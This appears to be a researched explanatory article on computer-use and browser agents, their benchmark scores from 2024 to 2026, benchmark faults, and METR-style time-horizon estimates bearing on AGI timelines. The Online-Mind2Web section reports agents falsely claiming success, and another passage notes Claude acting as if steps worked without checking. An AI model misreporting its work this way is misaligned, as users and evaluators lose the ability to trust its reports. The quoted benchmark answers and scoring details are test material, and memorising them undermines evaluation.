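# Computer-use and browser agents as evidence against short AGI timelines

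## What is a computer-use agent, and how did it enter the debate about AGI timelines?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical interface, much as a person does. A browser agent does this only inside a web browser. Developers usually connect a language model to other software by building a special tool for each job. A computer-use agent can do without most of these tools because it uses the buttons, menus and text fields that programmers made for people. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes this change as making "the model fit the tools", where developers had earlier made the tools fit the model.

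Much office work runs through such interfaces, so these agents bear on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2024 and 2025, AI systems improved quickly at programming and mathematics, while computer-use agents remained slow and unreliable. Sceptics took the gap as a sign that AGI was further off than many forecasters thought. In 2026, agents passed the human score on short desktop tasks and improved quickly on tasks that last hours. Both sides could use these results to test the sceptics' inference.

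### The working loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address on a shop's website. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot of the shop's home page. It writes out some reasoning, for instance that address settings are usually under the account menu, and then returns one action, a left click 1,180 pixels from the left edge of the image and 40 from the top. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so a surrounding program, called the harness, performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The account menu is now open, and the model chooses its next action.

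Over the next rounds, the agent clicks "Addresses" and then "Edit", triple-clicks the old street name to select it, types the new one over it, does the same for the postcode, and clicks "Save". Each round of observing and acting is called a step, and a job that takes a person half a minute can require ten steps. After the last click, the harness returns one more screenshot. If the page shows the new address, the model replies in text instead of requesting another action, and the loop ends. The complete attempt is called a rollout.

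OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the same cycle as perception, reasoning and action, and adds that the model works from both past and current screenshots. The harness also limits the number of steps. The sample code in Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, stops after ten rounds by default, and the address errand could easily use all ten.

A computer-use agent must find the exact place on the screen that an intended action refers to, a task researchers call grounding. Claude does this by working out how many pixels the cursor must move, and Anthropic found that training the model to count pixels accurately was critical. Small targets remained difficult. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel-wide checkbox on a very high-resolution display, which shrinks to about five pixels when the harness reduces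 the screenshot to a size that suits the model. The harness must then convert the model's coordinates back to those of the real screen, or every click will miss by a consistent offset.

The agent works from a series of screenshots, so if the shop displays "address saved" for only a second between two of them, the model never receives the message. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had worked without checking the result, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after every step and state whether the step succeeded.

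Most interface actions, according to Anthropic, are "perceptual and mechanical": the agent has to identify the right element and click it, which takes less reasoning than a coding or mathematics problem. Reasoning helps when the agent must plan a sequence of actions, recover from an unexpected dialog box, or compare the screen with its instructions. A little reasoning reduced the total text that the Claude 4.6 models of early 2026 produced, because they made fewer mistakes and had less to retry. The maximum reasoning setting raised the cost without improving accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7, however, got its best results at the maximum setting.

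Some agents can also now take more than one action per step. The 2026 version of Anthropic's tool lets the model return a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because each action usually depends on the one before.

### Screen, page structure or code

The agent in the example is screen-based. It needs only an image of the screen and a way to send mouse and keyboard input, so in principle it can operate any program a person can.

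A DOM-based browser agent reads the DOM, the structured text description of a web page from which the browser draws what people see. The harness in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* passes the model a simplified version listing links, text boxes and buttons, each with its label and a reference number. On the shop's address form, the model might find a text box labelled "Street" with the reference 7 and return a click on that reference, without having to work out pixel coordinates. A reference still works when the layout shifts, and for a typical page the list often takes less processing than a screenshot. The documentation of a widely used browser-automation tool, Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse*, also rates references as more reliable than coordinates for most web applications. References fail where the structure has no useful entry for what is on the screen, as with maps, drawing programs and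 remote desktops shown inside a page. The agent then needs screenshots, so many browser agents combine both methods.

Other agents avoid the interface. If the shop offers an API, which lets one program send requests directly to another, the agent can submit the new address in a single request without opening the page. It can also change a spreadsheet by running a script on the file instead of using menus. Strictly speaking, this is not computer use in the sense above, though commercial products combine the two approaches.

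Code can also operate the interface itself. OpenAI recommends that developers let its model GPT-6 Astra write scripts that move the mouse or control the browser, so that one call can combine many actions with loops and conditions. Such a script still depends on the screen or the page, whereas an API call does not. This difference affects how to interpret test results, because an agent that completes a spreadsheet task by editing the file has shown that it can program but has given little evidence of how well it handles menus.

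### The first public products

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta of computer use for developers on 22 October 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a browser agent for Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it had a visual browser, a text-based browser, a terminal for running code and direct access to APIs.

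The early products were erratic, as their makers acknowledged. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude clicked a control that stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another session, it left a coding task and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 computer tasks on which people scored about 72%.

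OpenAI published a handful of trials that show more clearly how uneven the agent's performance was. The model behind Operator entered a shopping list into a to-do application in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on a property site, given a budget and several other conditions, in three out of ten. It also succeeded in three out of ten searches for a concert hall in London, and in eight out of ten when the prompt specified the hours of the booking and pointed to the site's filters. Users had to stay available because Operator asked them to take over for logins and payment details and to approve significant actions such as submitting an order.

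### Reasoning models and AGI timelines

In the same months, work on reasoning models was moving much faster. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. Developers start with an ordinary language model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. In reinforcement learning, they give it a mathematics problem with a known answer and let it make many attempts, writing out its reasoning each time. An automatic test marks the answers, and the training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct ones.

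That mark is a checkable reward. In mathematics it can come from comparison with the known answer, and in programming from unit tests, short programs that run the model's code and check its output. Nobody has to read the work, so developers can repeat the exercise on a vast number of problems. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, wrote in a passage reproduced by Simon Willison (2025) that models trained this way develop "strategies that look like 'reasoning'" on their own, breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth until something works. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), writing about two early models of this type, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, summarized the idea as "Train the model to solve verifiable math and coding problems".

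Computer-use agents drew on the same methods. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model behind Operator, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places the later agent's model in the same family as o3, the successor to o1. Karpathy had worked on the problem at OpenAI years earlier, without a language model to build on. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that his project was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent clicked and typed more or less at random, and received rewards too rarely to learn anything.

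An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will match people across most intellectual work. AI's success in coding and mathematics encouraged short timelines, partly because the method seemed general. It required a capable language model and an automatic test, so a forecaster could reasonably expect similar gains on any task for which someone could write such a test.

Coding also mattered because AI research consists largely of programming. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that once AI becomes a superhuman coder, the discovery of better algorithms speeds up. AI then automates AI research completely, and progress speeds up again. Abilities that seem many years away, such as learning on the job as a person does, would then arrive within months. His median date for this "intelligence explosion" was 2028, a year later than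 his estimate when he wrote the scenario.

Computer use entered the argument in 2025, when the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken told Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Their example was an agent that a user could simply tell to do their taxes. It would search through email and shopping orders, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and submit the form. Patel bet against them. He gave even odds that AI would manage a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and compared the state of computer use to that of language models at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4.

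Kokotajlo expected his superhuman coder at roughly the same time, so he and Patel were close on that milestone. They disagreed about the next one, AI that learns on the job as well as a person. Patel gave it even odds by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028.

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents "can't do computer use", one of several shortcomings that he thought would take about a decade to work through. In December, Patel (2025) pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that many companies build RL environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic scorer, to teach models to navigate a browser or use Excel. He observed that people need no special training phase for every piece of software they might one day use.

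Sceptics of short AGI timelines point out that reasoning models improved most at tasks whose results are easy to check, above all programming and mathematics. Ordinary computer work, which fills much of the day in most offices, lagged well behind. The sceptics argue that the gains may therefore not spread to other intellectual work as quickly as short timelines require.

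## How have agents scored on short desktop and browser tasks since 2024?

The evidence for that lag came largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. When OpenAI launched Operator, it reported results on three of them: OSWorld for whole desktops, and WebArena and WebVoyager for browsers. The tasks are short, and people typically need about two minutes for each one on OSWorld and WebArena. Agents began far below the human scores on both of these benchmarks and passed the human score on OSWorld in early 2026.

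### How the tests work

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, and an admin site for managing an online store. It fills these with data from real sites and adds a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Everything runs on the tester's own machines, so a script can reset the sites to the same state before each run.

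WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, filled in with different details such as names and places. In one task, the agent must find which customer of a store has cancelled the most orders, and the scoring script accepts only the answer "Samantha Jones". When a correct answer can be worded in different ways, GPT-4 judges whether the meaning matches. When a task involves changing something, a program checks the result. For example, if the agent has to publish a forum post, the program opens the newest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the required words.

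Five computer science graduate students tried 170 of the tasks and completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41%. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible, it wrongly abandoned 54.9% of the feasible tasks, and it scored better overall without that instruction.

OSWorld covers more software. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the Ubuntu operating system and ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve more than one program. Another 30 are impossible by design, and the agent passes those only if it reports that they can't be done.

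In a typical task, the user tells the agent to "Fill all the blank cells in B1:E30" with the value from the cell above each one. Before the agent starts, a setup script places the spreadsheet on the virtual machine and opens it in LibreOffice Calc. Once the agent stops, a scoring script checks the result but not the steps the agent took. Such checks take a lot of work to write. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours building *OSWorld*, which has 134 different scoring functions.

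The human score on OSWorld, 72.36%, comes from computer science students who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. Their median time was 112 seconds, and on tasks that took longer than three minutes they succeeded only about half the time. Epoch AI, a research group that later audited the benchmark, cites an analysis in which the median task required at least six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands. About 12% of tasks required more than 20.

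In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested their agent on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. The agent completed 59.1% of them. They adapted some tasks from an older benchmark, had GPT-4 Turbo generate many more, and checked that the answers were available on the sites. Because live sites change, only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable list of correct answers, and the rest have to be judged by reviewing what the agent did. The researchers relied mainly on human judges but also tried GPT-4V, which agreed with the humans 85.3% of the time.

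### Scores on OSWorld

The table lists leading OSWorld scores since the benchmark's release. The scores form two series because XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, replaced the original tasks with a repaired set in July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repairs and gives new results for the agents available then. Scores for later models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, press reports by heise (*GPT-5.4*) and Aigazine, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results.

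| Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading a text description of the screen | 12.2% | *OSWorld* |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 15 steps | 14.9% | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 50 steps | 22.0% | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | CUA, the model behind Operator | 38.1% | OpenAI |
| *28 July 2025* | *Test changes to OSWorld-Verified* | | |
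| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | XLANG Lab |
| July 2025 | CoAct-1, an agent that can also write code | 60.8% | XLANG Lab |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 61% | Aigazine |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | heise |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yutori |

GPT-5.4 was the first model to pass the human score by a clear margin. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed it, but only by 0.3 percentage points, which is about one task on this benchmark.

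The first agents failed mainly at grounding, which means finding the right place on the screen to act. In a sample of 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents, more than three quarters included inaccurate clicks, often after the model had written down a sensible plan. The 12.2% in the first row also overstates the early agents' ability, because that agent received a list of the elements on the screen with their positions. The best model working from screenshots alone scored 5.8%. Small disturbances also caused failures. On 28 tasks that one agent completed about half the time, its success fell by 60 to 80% when researchers moved or shrank the windows or covered the screen with irrelevant programs.

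Performance also varied greatly with the software. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 54.2% of operating-system tasks, many of which suit typed commands, but only 7.7% of tasks in office programs. The human testers scored between 70% and 75% in every category.

Differences of a few points between rows mean little, since developers ran the test under different conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained seven points when Anthropic raised the limit from 15 steps to 50. In XLANG Lab's runs, OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0%, depending on how many steps it was allowed. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reports that the company moved Ubuntu's dock, the strip of program icons, from the left edge of the screen to the right because its model performed better that way.

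### The repairs of July 2025 and Epoch AI's audit

XLANG Lab gathered about 300 reports of faults in OSWorld from users including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. A team of around ten people spent two months dealing with them. Some tasks broke because websites changed. The car rental site Budget.com added a test to keep out bots, and speedtest.net removed the export function that one task depended on. Other tasks did not start in the right state. In one, the setup script was supposed to move the cursor to the ninth line of a document, but it sometimes sent the keystrokes before LibreOffice had finished loading.

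Many of the remaining faults penalized correct work. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, and the repaired script had to accept both. The designers had marked another task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, as impossible, but an agent did it by installing an extension. XLANG Lab mostly corrected the scoring scripts and left the tasks as they were.

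Such repairs can raise scores without any improvement in the agents, so the OSWorld team asks developers to compare new results only with others from the repaired version. The same caution applies to the human score, which XLANG Lab carried over from the original study. The students tested in 2024 faced many faults that had been fixed by the time the agents took the test in 2026. People would probably do somewhat better on the repaired version, especially if they use the programs every day. That could account for GPT-5.4's 2.6-point lead over the human score, but it is less likely to account for Claude Fable 5's lead of nearly 14 points.

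An Epoch AI researcher reviewed what the repaired tasks require, covering all 361 in common use, which leave out eight that need a Google Drive account. A second researcher checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short Python programs. The task with blank spreadsheet cells is one example, because the scoring function accepts a file edited with a script. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a Python package for spreadsheets in the middle of a task, although its harness had given it no special tool for running code.

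Part of the rise in OSWorld scores may therefore come from better programming. CoAct-1 scored 60.8% in July 2025, partly by writing code, when Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9%. By August 2026, however, the official results listed Claude Fable 5, with a score of 86.0%, among agents that had no separate channel for code and no text description of the screen. It could still have opened a terminal and typed commands, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, but over half of the tasks offer little opportunity for that, so an agent could not score 86% without using the graphical interface competently.

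Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet. The script checks only that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent passes even if it makes the sheet too small to read. In another, the user asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script fails any agent that does not set both times to noon. About 10% of tasks also rely on live websites. XLANG Lab has continued to edit the instructions since July 2025 and had changed roughly another tenth of them by the time of the audit.

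With this many faulty tasks, agents scoring near 90% have little room to improve. Some of the errors favour the agent, so scores above 90% are possible, but the ranking of the leading agents is no longer a good guide to which is best at using a computer.

### Browser tests and live websites

Agents seemed much closer to people on the browser benchmarks at the start of 2025. OpenAI's CUA scored 58.1% on WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager. Agents built specially for browsers had already reached 57.1% and 87.0%, but CUA matched them using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple.

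Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, suspected that such results were too good. They built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without otherwise using the website. It succeeded on 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, so about half of the sample required hardly any of the browsing that the benchmark is supposed to test.

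They therefore assembled a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Most of the tasks came from an older human-written collection, and the researchers discarded any that were ambiguous or no longer possible. The search-only agent solved 22% of a sample of the tasks. In the main experiment, each of six agents started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

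Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, and the computer-use agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of those four was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, so a year of work on several newer agents had produced no measurable gain over it. Browser Use, one of the newer agents, had reported a success rate near 90% on WebVoyager but scored 30.0% on these tasks.

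Part of that drop came from harder tasks, as the search-only agent's results show, and part came from the scoring. Browser Use's developers had relied on WebVoyager's automatic judge, which takes the agent's final message into account. Agents sometimes wrongly reported success, and the judge counted those tasks as successes. In the new study, the WebVoyager method with GPT-4o matched human judgments only 73.9% of the time, well below the rate that He and colleagues had found for their own agent.

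Almost 58% of Operator's failures involved filters and sorting, such as a wrong price range or date. It completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, which a person could finish in five steps or fewer, but all the agents did much worse on longer tasks. Even when Operator succeeded, it used 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and a difficult task could take it 44 minutes.

WebArena, by contrast, understated agents' success because its strict scripts failed a good deal of acceptable work. Xue and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which people reviewed attempts that the scripts had already scored. The reviewers judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded in 55.1% of its attempts, while the scripts had passed 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%. A reader in 2025 could therefore have been too optimistic or too pessimistic about browser agents, depending on the benchmark.

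Later results on live sites depended heavily on the harness. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an independent testing project, ran 12 models on Online-Mind2Web with two harnesses. The best score was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness, and the run cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in Browser Use, but that run cost $1,577. Both scores were well below Operator's from the spring, although human judges graded Operator and it ran in a harness that OpenAI had built for its own model.

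Scores on live websites rose sharply in 2026. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4, working from screenshots, scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of OpenAI's earlier Atlas browser. If the scoring was comparable, the share of failed tasks fell from almost 40% with Operator to about 7% with GPT-5.4. Scores rose much less on WebArena-Verified, a later version of WebArena. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3%, two points above GPT-5.2 and still below the 78.2% that people had scored on the original.

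### Scores compared with real use

In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes trying three agents in June 2025: Operator, Anthropic's computer-use agent and one from the Chinese startup Manus. He gave Operator a photo of a shopping list and asked it to order the 16 items he had ticked. Operator included several items he had not ticked, left out the Cheerios, and read a "5" beside the bananas as "15". After he corrected the list, Operator easily found the right branch of his supermarket and put 13 of the 16 items in the cart.

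A second attempt went worse. The site logged Operator out halfway through, and after Lee logged it back in, Operator began wrongly reporting that some products were unavailable for delivery. It needed more than 30 minutes and several interventions to fill the cart, a job Lee did himself in under four minutes. The other two agents did even worse, and Lee concluded that none of the three was close to ready for practical use.

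One person's trial on one kind of errand is weak evidence about agents in general, but this one fits the benchmark results of the time. Searching for and choosing sixteen products is a much longer job than the median OSWorld task, which takes six actions, and Operator was already failing more than a third of the shorter tasks on live websites. Lee expected developers to fix the mistakes, but he still doubted that people would want to visit a website through an agent when they could use it themselves.

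*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of agents, judged by ordinary users on a public website. Visitors could choose a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, add their own files or web pages, and type in any task. Two anonymous agents then attempted it on identical virtual machines while the visitor watched. The visitor marked each attempt as correct or not and voted for the better one. After removing duplicates and unsuitable tasks, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents, all based on models from 2024 and 2025. Most participants were paid.

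The votes produce a rating for each agent on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. If one agent is rated *d* points above another, the expected chance that users prefer it is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points and Operator fourth with 1,064, so the expected chance that users prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator is about 64%.

| Agent | Users' tasks judged correct | OSWorld score |
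|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.0% | 43.9% (Verified) |
| CoAct-1 | 41.8% | 60.8% (Verified) |
| Operator | 37.4% | 38.1% (original) |
| GPT-5 | 34.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | – |

Wang and colleagues stress how much the rankings differ from those on fixed benchmarks, but the success rates differ less. Operator did about as well on users' tasks as on OSWorld, and Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat better. CoAct-1 was the large exception, scoring 19 points lower on users' tasks. Its results rest on only 110 votes, but the researchers identified a plausible cause. CoAct-1 wrote code for tasks that called for a few clicks, and when the code failed, nothing on the screen revealed the error. This supports Epoch AI's concern that programming skill can raise an agent's OSWorld score without making it equally useful to ordinary people.

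Users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out necessary details, such as which file to use. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many, but OSWorld gives no credit for sensible questions. The agents also lost track of information in long or repetitive jobs and made small editing errors, such as adding new text after the old instead of replacing it.

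No comparable set of votes covers 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 44% to 86% on OSWorld-Verified carried over to tasks that users make up themselves.

### Was progress slow?

In June 2025, progress could easily have looked slow. The best published OSWorld score had risen from 12.2% in April 2024 to 38.1% in January 2025, but then seemed to stall. According to Aigazine, the leading models had only just passed 40% by mid-2025, little more than half the human score. Most of the browser agents that Xue and colleagues studied were no better than one from early 2024, and the best product Lee could find took half an hour to buy groceries.

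The best score rose by about 63 points between April 2024 and March 2026, or 2.7 points a month, and the rate over the first nine months was almost the same. A straight line through the scores of April 2024 and January 2025 would have reached the human level in early 2026, which is when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed it. The match is partly a coincidence because the test changed in July 2025, and no percentage can rise in a straight line forever. Still, the information available by January 2025 gave little reason to expect that agents would need many years to match humans on short desktop tasks.

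Progress was less even for any single developer. OpenAI's scores rose modestly for most of 2025, from 38.1% for CUA in January to 47.3% for GPT-5.2 on the repaired test. GPT-5.4 then scored 75.0%, a jump of almost 28 points.

When Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents "can't do computer use", Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing about 61% of OSWorld's tasks. His remark was already too strong as a description of two-minute tasks, but he was discussing what an AI system would need in order to work like an employee. OSWorld measures little of that, because its tasks take a median of six actions. The OSWorld team drew a similar conclusion and released a successor in June 2026, *OSWorld2.0*, with tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

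## How far behind coding and mathematics were they?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) provides a common scale for measuring how far computer-use agents trailed AI systems for programming and mathematics. The paper, by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of task it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. OSWorld percentages alone are not enough for this comparison, because a model that completes 40% of two-minute tasks is much less capable than one that completes 40% of two-hour tasks.

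In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this scale to nine existing benchmarks. Computer-use agents came out about two years behind AI systems for software and reasoning but were improving at a similar rate.

### How METR turns scores into time

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

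The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, copying a thousand invoices into an accounting program would count as a short task, though it could keep a clerk busy for weeks.

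To estimate a horizon, METR assumes that a model's success rate falls with task length in a regular way:

logit(*p*) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the success rate, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the time horizon. The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*). When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and *p* is 50%. The slope β determines how sharply the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by 45%. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

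For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels and could estimate both *h* and β. For OSWorld it had only overall percentages, and a single overall score isn't enough to estimate both. It therefore set β to about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon *h* at which the predicted score matched the actual one.

The method also requires data on how long humans take on every benchmark, and these data varied greatly in quality. METR had mostly timed professionals on its own software tasks. For a set of programming puzzles, the researcher Thomas Kwa used his own median times from preparing for job interviews, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. He also timed himself on 28 mathematics problems and got 24 right.

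OSWorld's designers had timed people on its tasks, but those people often failed. METR therefore divided the times by the human success rate of 72.36%, which raised the median from 112 seconds to about 155. The adjusted time is the average total that people would spend on a task if one after another tried it until somebody succeeded.

The formula works only where longer tasks are harder for AI, and on some benchmarks they are only slightly harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. METR considered such a figure meaningless and left video out of its main analysis.

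### The results of July 2025

In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the leading models' horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On METR's own software tasks, the horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled about every four months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at one to a few minutes.

METR considered inaccurate clicking as an explanation for the short computer-use horizons, since the OSWorld team had found it in most failures. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can avoid the problem by reading the page's DOM, so inaccurate clicking alone probably does not explain the gap with coding and mathematics.

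METR found that computer-use horizons were much shorter than those for software and reasoning but were doubling about as fast. The two-year lag is consistent with this. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer-use agents would need just under two years to reach the level that software models had already reached.

In this period, computer-use agents were bad at their work but were improving about as fast as coding models, so "slow" is a poor description of their progress. The word fits Tesla's self-driving software much better. In METR's data, the distance the software covered before a driver had to take over doubled only about every 20 months, while the horizon on one mathematics contest doubled about every three months.

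People who followed both kinds of AI could still easily think that computer use was falling further behind. Suppose the computer-use horizon grows from 2 to 4 minutes, enough to fill in a slightly longer form, while the coding horizon grows from 100 to 200 minutes, enough to do an afternoon's work. Both have doubled, but the difference between them has grown from 98 minutes to 196.

### Horizons for computer use, worked out

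The same formula gives rough horizons for the OSWorld scores of 2024 to 2026. The illustrative calculations below treat every OSWorld task as 155 seconds long. METR used the spread of task lengths, and doing so here would move most of the results somewhat further from 155 seconds.

The leading models had just passed 40% on OSWorld by mid-2025. The odds at 40% are 0.4/0.6, whose natural logarithm is −0.405. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68, so the horizon is 0.68 doublings below the task length of 155 seconds, or 155 × 2^(−0.68) ≈ 97 seconds. METR's software horizon of about 100 minutes was about 60 times as long, within METR's published range of 40 to 100 times.

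*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired version of the original test. The same steps give a horizon of about 17 minutes, which is 2.7 doublings above 155 seconds. That is well beyond the length of most tasks in the benchmark, and METR warns that its method can produce large errors this far from the median.

OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks, with a median that takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 met every requirement on 20.6% of the tasks, a measure called strict completion. If all the tasks took 1.6 hours, the horizon would be about 20 minutes, close to the estimate from the short tasks.

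The table shows how much these results depend on β.

| Test and score | Assumed task length | Horizon if β = 0.4 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, 40% | 155 seconds | 77 seconds | 97 seconds | 117 seconds |
| OSWorld-Verified, 83.5% | 155 seconds | 43 minutes | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% | 1.6 hours | 9 minutes | 20 minutes | 38 minutes |

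The choice of β matters little for the 40% score, because a model that succeeds almost half the time must have a horizon close to the length of the tasks, but it matters a great deal for the other two scores. Claude Opus 4.8 took both tests, so we can solve for both β and the horizon from its two scores, which give a β of about 0.57 and a horizon of about 19 minutes. This is some support for METR's assumed value, though the tasks in the two tests differ in much more than length.

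The OSWorld 2.0 estimate also depends on what counts as success. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, meaning it met a little over half of the requirements in an average task. Treating that as a success rate would give a horizon of about two hours, six times as long as the estimate based on strict completion. Strict completion gives a fairer comparison with software, because METR also counts each attempt at a software task as a success or a failure.

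On this scale, the nearly linear rise in OSWorld percentages looks roughly exponential. GPT-4's 12.2% in April 2024 corresponds to a horizon of about 16 seconds, and the 38.1% from Operator's model in January 2025 to about 88 seconds. The horizon doubled about six times from April 2024 to June 2026, or once every four to five months. Repairs to the test and differences between harnesses make this estimate imprecise, but it is close to the doubling time of about four months that METR found for software.

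### The gap in 2026

Software horizons grew quickly over the same period. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

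The 27-hour software horizon is 80 to 95 times the computer-use horizon of 17 to 20 minutes, compared with a 60-fold ratio in mid-2025. However, the computer-use scores were available by June 2026, and the software result came out five months later. If software horizons doubled every 3.6 months throughout, the longest in June was about ten hours, or 30 to 36 times the computer-use horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which corresponds to a computer-use horizon of about 8 minutes. Its software horizon was 90 times as long, but the 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives for the software horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ratio could therefore be from 40 to almost 500, even before allowing for errors in the computer-use estimate.

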